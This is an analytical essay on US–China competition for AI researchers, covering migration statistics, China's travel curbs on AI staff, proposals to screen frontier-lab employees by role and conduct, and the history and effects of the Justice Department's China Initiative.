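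Ma and Yang's study is also the source of a much-repeated figure. The New York Times article that The Straits Times carried in October 2026 said that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US, only one in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) likewise described that one researcher as making a "reverse move" from the US to China. Readers could easily conclude that hardly any Chinese researchers go home.

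Ma and Yang's ratio compares the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the US with the number of US-origin researchers in China. Someone who took a first degree at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate in California and then returned to Beijing is in neither group. So the ratio shows how rarely Americans go to work in China but doesn't give a return rate for Chinese researchers. It was 46 to one in 2022, so the imbalance is shrinking.

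Their "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the US in 2025 is roughly the number of people in the sample who work in the US minus the number who took their first degree there. It therefore reflects moves made over whole careers, not in one year. For the same reason, the effects of the visa restrictions and research cuts since 2025 may not be visible yet, as IANS notes.

### Beijing's efforts to get them back

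The Chinese government competes for these researchers through its Qiming programme, which offers scientists recruited from abroad salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Frontier labs pay far more, so the salary is more likely to attract a postdoctoral researcher than a senior engineer at Google. China's new visa for scientists could help Chinese-born Americans who gave up their Chinese passports, though Chinese citizens don't need it. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers returning to China.

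Beijing is also making it harder for top AI talent to leave China. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the government had extended the rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026).

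Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the government has not published a list of who is covered. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese account of the September report, stresses that the restrictions are not a complete travel ban and may not apply to every restricted employee's family. The published law is narrower. Since 15 September, it has allowed the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

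Chinese officials became more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

China's curbs on its AI engineers strengthen the case for openness. A government that treats these engineers as strategic assets would presumably welcome more of them from the United States. A researcher who goes home to a sensitive job may also find it hard to leave again, so the US could not easily reverse the loss. The rules may also push ambitious people to emigrate early in their careers, before Beijing considers them important enough to restrict, according to InternetUA, but the US would benefit only if it let them in.

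Supporters of exclusion can point to reports that relatives of AI researchers need permission to go on holiday. This is much less serious than threatening someone's parents, but it gives officials something to withhold from the family. However, the reports concern people who work in China and don't show Beijing using this power against anyone at an American lab.

### Yang Zhilin and the know-how that goes home

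The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left the United States matter more than their number suggests. Two founded start-ups, two took senior positions at large technology companies and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a computer science doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download and run.

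Supporters of openness see Yang as an example of what America loses when researchers like him leave. Sheehan and Zhuang also use his career to show how closely the two countries' research communities remain connected, since American start-ups now build products on Kimi. Hawks can see the same story as a warning, because an American university trained a man who went on to build one of America's main competitors.

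A ban on Chinese nationals at frontier labs would not have stopped Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, from earning his doctorate in the United States. A ban on student visas would have. But he would still have been a gifted Tsinghua graduate in Beijing, and it's hard to know how much later Moonshot would have appeared, if at all. He is also not typical. Kaiming He, who led the work on one of the most cited papers of the century at Microsoft's lab in Beijing, moved to the United States and now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. When a few people matter this much, a retention rate of 87% could mean either a large loss or a very large gain.

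The hawks' reply doesn't depend on Yang, however. Without stealing anything, researchers who go home can take with them what Aschenbrenner called algorithmic secrets, including which experiments failed and which apparently minor choices made a training run work. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, on what happens when fewer people cross borders: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Li considers this a loss, but it is the purpose of the policy for someone who wants to keep American methods away from China.

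How much this matters depends on how much China still has to learn from returnees. None of the core contributors to R1, DeepSeek's first big reasoning model, held a degree from outside China. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a study from Stanford and its Hoover Institution that found, more broadly, that China now produces frontier researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad. The study also found that China is winning back people who had spent years at American institutions. As China's own training improves, it gains less from each researcher who returns, including those whom America expels. Supporters of openness therefore can't easily use R1 to dismiss the leak of know-how while also claiming that every expelled researcher would greatly benefit Beijing.

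Some researchers who leave a US lab join another one, so their knowledge stays in the country. According to Metz and Tan, a researcher named Yao Shunyu wrote in 2025 that he had moved from Anthropic to Google partly because he objected to Anthropic's public statements about China. Another researcher with the same name left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025, which is much closer to what supporters of restrictions fear.

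The know-how argument is strongest against future hiring, because people who never join a lab don't learn its methods there. It is a weak reason to dismiss the Chinese nationals whom labs already employ. They know the current methods, and if every American frontier lab were closed to them, Chinese companies would be among the few employers that could make full use of what they know.

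## The case for screening by role and conduct

Some writers would restrict access inside a lab instead of restricting whom it hires. The lab would work out which of its assets would do the most damage if they leaked, give few people access to them, and check those people's ties and behaviour. Chinese citizens could work there, and anyone who wanted access to those assets, including Americans, would face the same checks.

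In a Just Security article in July 2026, a few weeks after the Commerce order against Anthropic, Khawam and Schnabel worked out how frontier labs could screen by role and conduct. They build on the technology control plan, an employer's written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have long used such plans to employ foreigners without breaking the deemed-export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation.

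AI labs would have to change the template in one respect. An aircraft maker can record who opened which drawing, but file records would not be enough for a lab, because an unreleased AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

### Three levels of checking

Most employees, such as those who work on billing software, would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people.

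A review of "substantive contacts" abroad would cover employees who use unreleased models or who test models for dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Khawam and Schnabel take the term from an arms-export regulation that lets approved foreign companies share American defence data with employees of other nationalities. The reviewer looks for regular travel to countries of concern, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties.

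Khawam and Schnabel would apply the strictest checks to the few people who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards. For this group, they would adapt the government's security clearance guidelines, which weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. These employees would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the checks would continue for as long as they had access.

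The middle level is less neutral than it looks, because "continuing contact" with Chinese citizens includes phoning one's mother in Chengdu. The arms-export regulation also presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in an embargoed country such as China is a risk, unless the State Department decides otherwise. A lab that copied the whole rule would still exclude most Chinese nationals. The proposal differs from a ban only if reviewers treat family contact as a reason to look more closely, not to refuse.

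### Government help and legal limits

A company can check a job applicant's degree, but it has little chance of finding out whether his former supervisor works for Chinese intelligence. The government might know. On 5 June, a week before the Commerce order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, but agencies don't have to offer it and labs don't have to accept. The memorandum contains no test of nationality or birthplace.

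Government help could also address a problem that California law creates for labs. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody should give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it covers. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. Alternatively, Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of roles.

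Secrecy can harm the employee. If officials confuse her with someone else, she may lose her post without learning why. Such a mistake is plausible in AI, where two prominent researchers are named Yao Shunyu.

Federal law limits how a lab may choose whom to screen. Title VII's ban on national-origin discrimination protects foreign workers as well as Americans. The Immigration and Nationality Act separately bars discrimination by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. That ban doesn't protect workers on visas, but a lab that hired Canadians on work visas and refused Chinese citizens on the same visas would still risk a national-origin claim under Title VII.

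Employers have got into trouble even when trying to follow export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had made green-card holders show their foreign passports, which the law didn't require them to do. The safest course for a lab is to decide which roles need vetting and ask everyone in those roles the same questions.

### What the labs say and do

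The heads of the two best-known labs have warned about theft without calling for a ban on Chinese-born staff. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that some secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, and he named China as a country known for industrial espionage. In a July 2024 Washington Post article about competition with authoritarian governments, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged American companies to stop hackers from taking model weights and training data.

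We can infer little about how Anthropic or OpenAI treats Chinese applicants from their public positions on China and immigration. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, but that rule is about customers. That same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman told CNBC that America needed to bring in the smartest people, but he was answering a question about the new H-1B fee.

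The labs' security practice has moved towards limiting access. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, summarised a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks and blocked unapproved connections to outside networks. Under a practice called "information tenting", it also limited who could know about a sensitive project and where they could discuss it. OpenAI had said that Chinese rivals were targeting it, though Wilkins noted that Meta was also poaching its researchers at the time.

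Former staff describe much looser controls. Five people familiar with the matter said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The company kept most of its code in one shared repository. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive work sits in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. One source said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

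According to a court filing described in the same article, the Saudi engineer whom the FBI arrested in October had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. A log of queries might have revealed the searches, and a review of contacts might have revealed his contact with the royal. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter controls on employee access.

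In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI labs were hiring from US intelligence agencies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees, even senior vice-presidents, can't enter without prior approval. Anthropic told the newspaper that it already has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but outsiders can't tell how strict these are or whether they affect Chinese staff more than others.

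In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned of applicants with false identities, and of governments or competitors that might pressure employees after they join. A ban based on passports does little to stop applicants with false identities, since they can also fake their nationality.

### The precedent of the China Initiative

Most people with ties to China were born there or have parents who were. Scrutiny of ties can therefore turn into scrutiny of ancestry, and critics say this happened under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched it to counter economic espionage and other threats to American technology, including threats to "universities and research institutions" (quoted in Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*).

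The department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so outsiders had to reconstruct the totals. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 individual defendants. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) gives the same number of defendants. By the magazine's count, 130 defendants (88%) were of Chinese heritage, and 40 (27%) had pleaded guilty or been convicted. The 27% is not comparable to an ordinary conviction rate, because many cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, where American police couldn't arrest them.

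Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Many of the others did not involve spying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. The most prominent accusation was failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants.

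Gang Chen, a Chinese-born American citizen and professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, was charged under the Justice Department's China Initiative. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, who was born in China and held Canadian citizenship, was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative, and a judge acquitted him. Both men were charged under a test based on conduct, although neither was a Chinese national.

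The Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" on 23 February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from several states. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, said his review had found no sign of biased decisions, but he concluded that grouping cases by country had made people think the department applied a lower standard to anyone with family ties to China.

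Defenders of the initiative argue that the defendants' backgrounds reflect whom Beijing recruits. In 2020 the Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, Tromblay (2025) calls insiders the most damaging channel of Chinese espionage and blames recruitment schemes such as Thousand Talents. On this view, an undisclosed contract with a Chinese university matters because recruitment may start with it. Defenders can also cite Charles Lieber, a white Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted of lying about his part in Thousand Talents.

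Court records from before the initiative are inconclusive. Andrew Kim's study *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* used names to classify defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act and found that the Chinese share rose from 17% in the years to 2009 to 52% afterwards. Kim couldn't rule out that Chinese defendants had committed more of the crimes. A later study, the Committee of 100's *New Research Shows Significant Racial Disparities Against Chinese and Asians*, found that people of Asian descent were less likely to be convicted once charged. If prosecutors had applied the same standard to everyone, one would expect similar conviction rates, so this is some evidence that they brought weaker cases against Asian defendants. However, the Committee of 100 is a Chinese American advocacy group, and names are a rough guide to ancestry.

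Some Republicans want to revive the programme. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that included an instruction to do so. NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback* quotes Tom Cole, the committee's chairman, as saying that the bill "stands firm against Communist China's theft of American technology". Congress removed the instruction in January 2026 after 82 groups campaigned against it, according to Advancing Justice–AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

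Some lawyers think the China Initiative has returned without the name. In June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, spoke of "an era of China Initiative 2.0", according to *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026). Fisher added that most of the new investigations had not yet led to charges. He sees many such cases in his work, but this is a defence lawyer's impression, and no one has published a count.

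### Did the scrutiny drive scientists away?

The most cited evidence is a survey by Xie and colleagues, published in the journal PNAS in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities responded online. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, usually because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. This reluctance was especially common among engineers and computer scientists.

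Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest, and they warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm. Frightened people had more reason to answer, and respondents may have wanted to make a point. The survey still shows that roughly 800 established scientists had considered leaving, but it can't show that 61% of all Chinese-origin faculty had, or how many would actually go.

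In 2021 the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 surveyed scientists of Chinese and other descent, and 1,949 people at 83 universities replied, according to Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance*. About half of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with about 12% of the others. People chose whether to answer, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

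Data on departures avoid this problem but have others. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved from the United States to China. By 2018, the annual number of moves had already grown to several times its 2005–2010 level. It then rose faster, except among junior life scientists. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions estimates that departures rose 75% after 2018 and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. Most Chinese-origin scientists stayed, and some of the growth in departures would have happened anyway because Chinese universities were offering better pay and jobs. The pandemic also fell in the same period.

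*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) provides data closer to AI, covering 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent. Nearly half had seven years' experience or less, which the paper cites as a sign that older colleagues had left. But it also reports that the group had grown by about 10% a year. At that rate the group would nearly double in seven years, so about half its members would have joined in that time even if nobody had left.

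The best-designed work concerns medicine. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, into scientists' foreign ties. Afterwards, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences than those whose foreign partners were elsewhere, and their papers had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said the investigations had hurt their research, and two had lost their funding for several years. About half of the 12 were of Chinese heritage, so the damage wasn't confined to one ethnic group. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) makes a similar comparison and looks at scientists who adapted by changing their research topics.

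None of these studies covers frontier labs, whose staff don't depend on federal grants and whose employers can tell them what to disclose. Lab staff may not share the fear of disclosure forms, but they could still fear being investigated because of their relatives, and that fear would also affect the doctoral students the labs hope to hire.

### Pressure that begins after hiring

Hawks object that vetting misses people whom Beijing coerces after they join. Continuous vetting helps only if the pressure leaves a trace the employer can see, such as an unexplained trip or payment, and a phone call from home leaves none.

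Supporters of screening reply that access limits work even when no one knows who the insider is. If two people must approve any copy of the weights, and the system caps how much data can leave the building, neither an engineer frightened by Beijing nor a bribed American can take them alone. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google went on for almost a year, long enough for a good monitoring system to detect them.

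This reply works much better for model weights than for methods, which a researcher can memorise. The only way to protect methods is to let fewer people learn each one, which slows research. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne.

Labs would also benefit from making it safe for employees to report threats. An engineer whose family is under pressure has good reason to tell the security team if it will help him and move him to other work, but to keep quiet if he expects to lose his job, and his visa with it.
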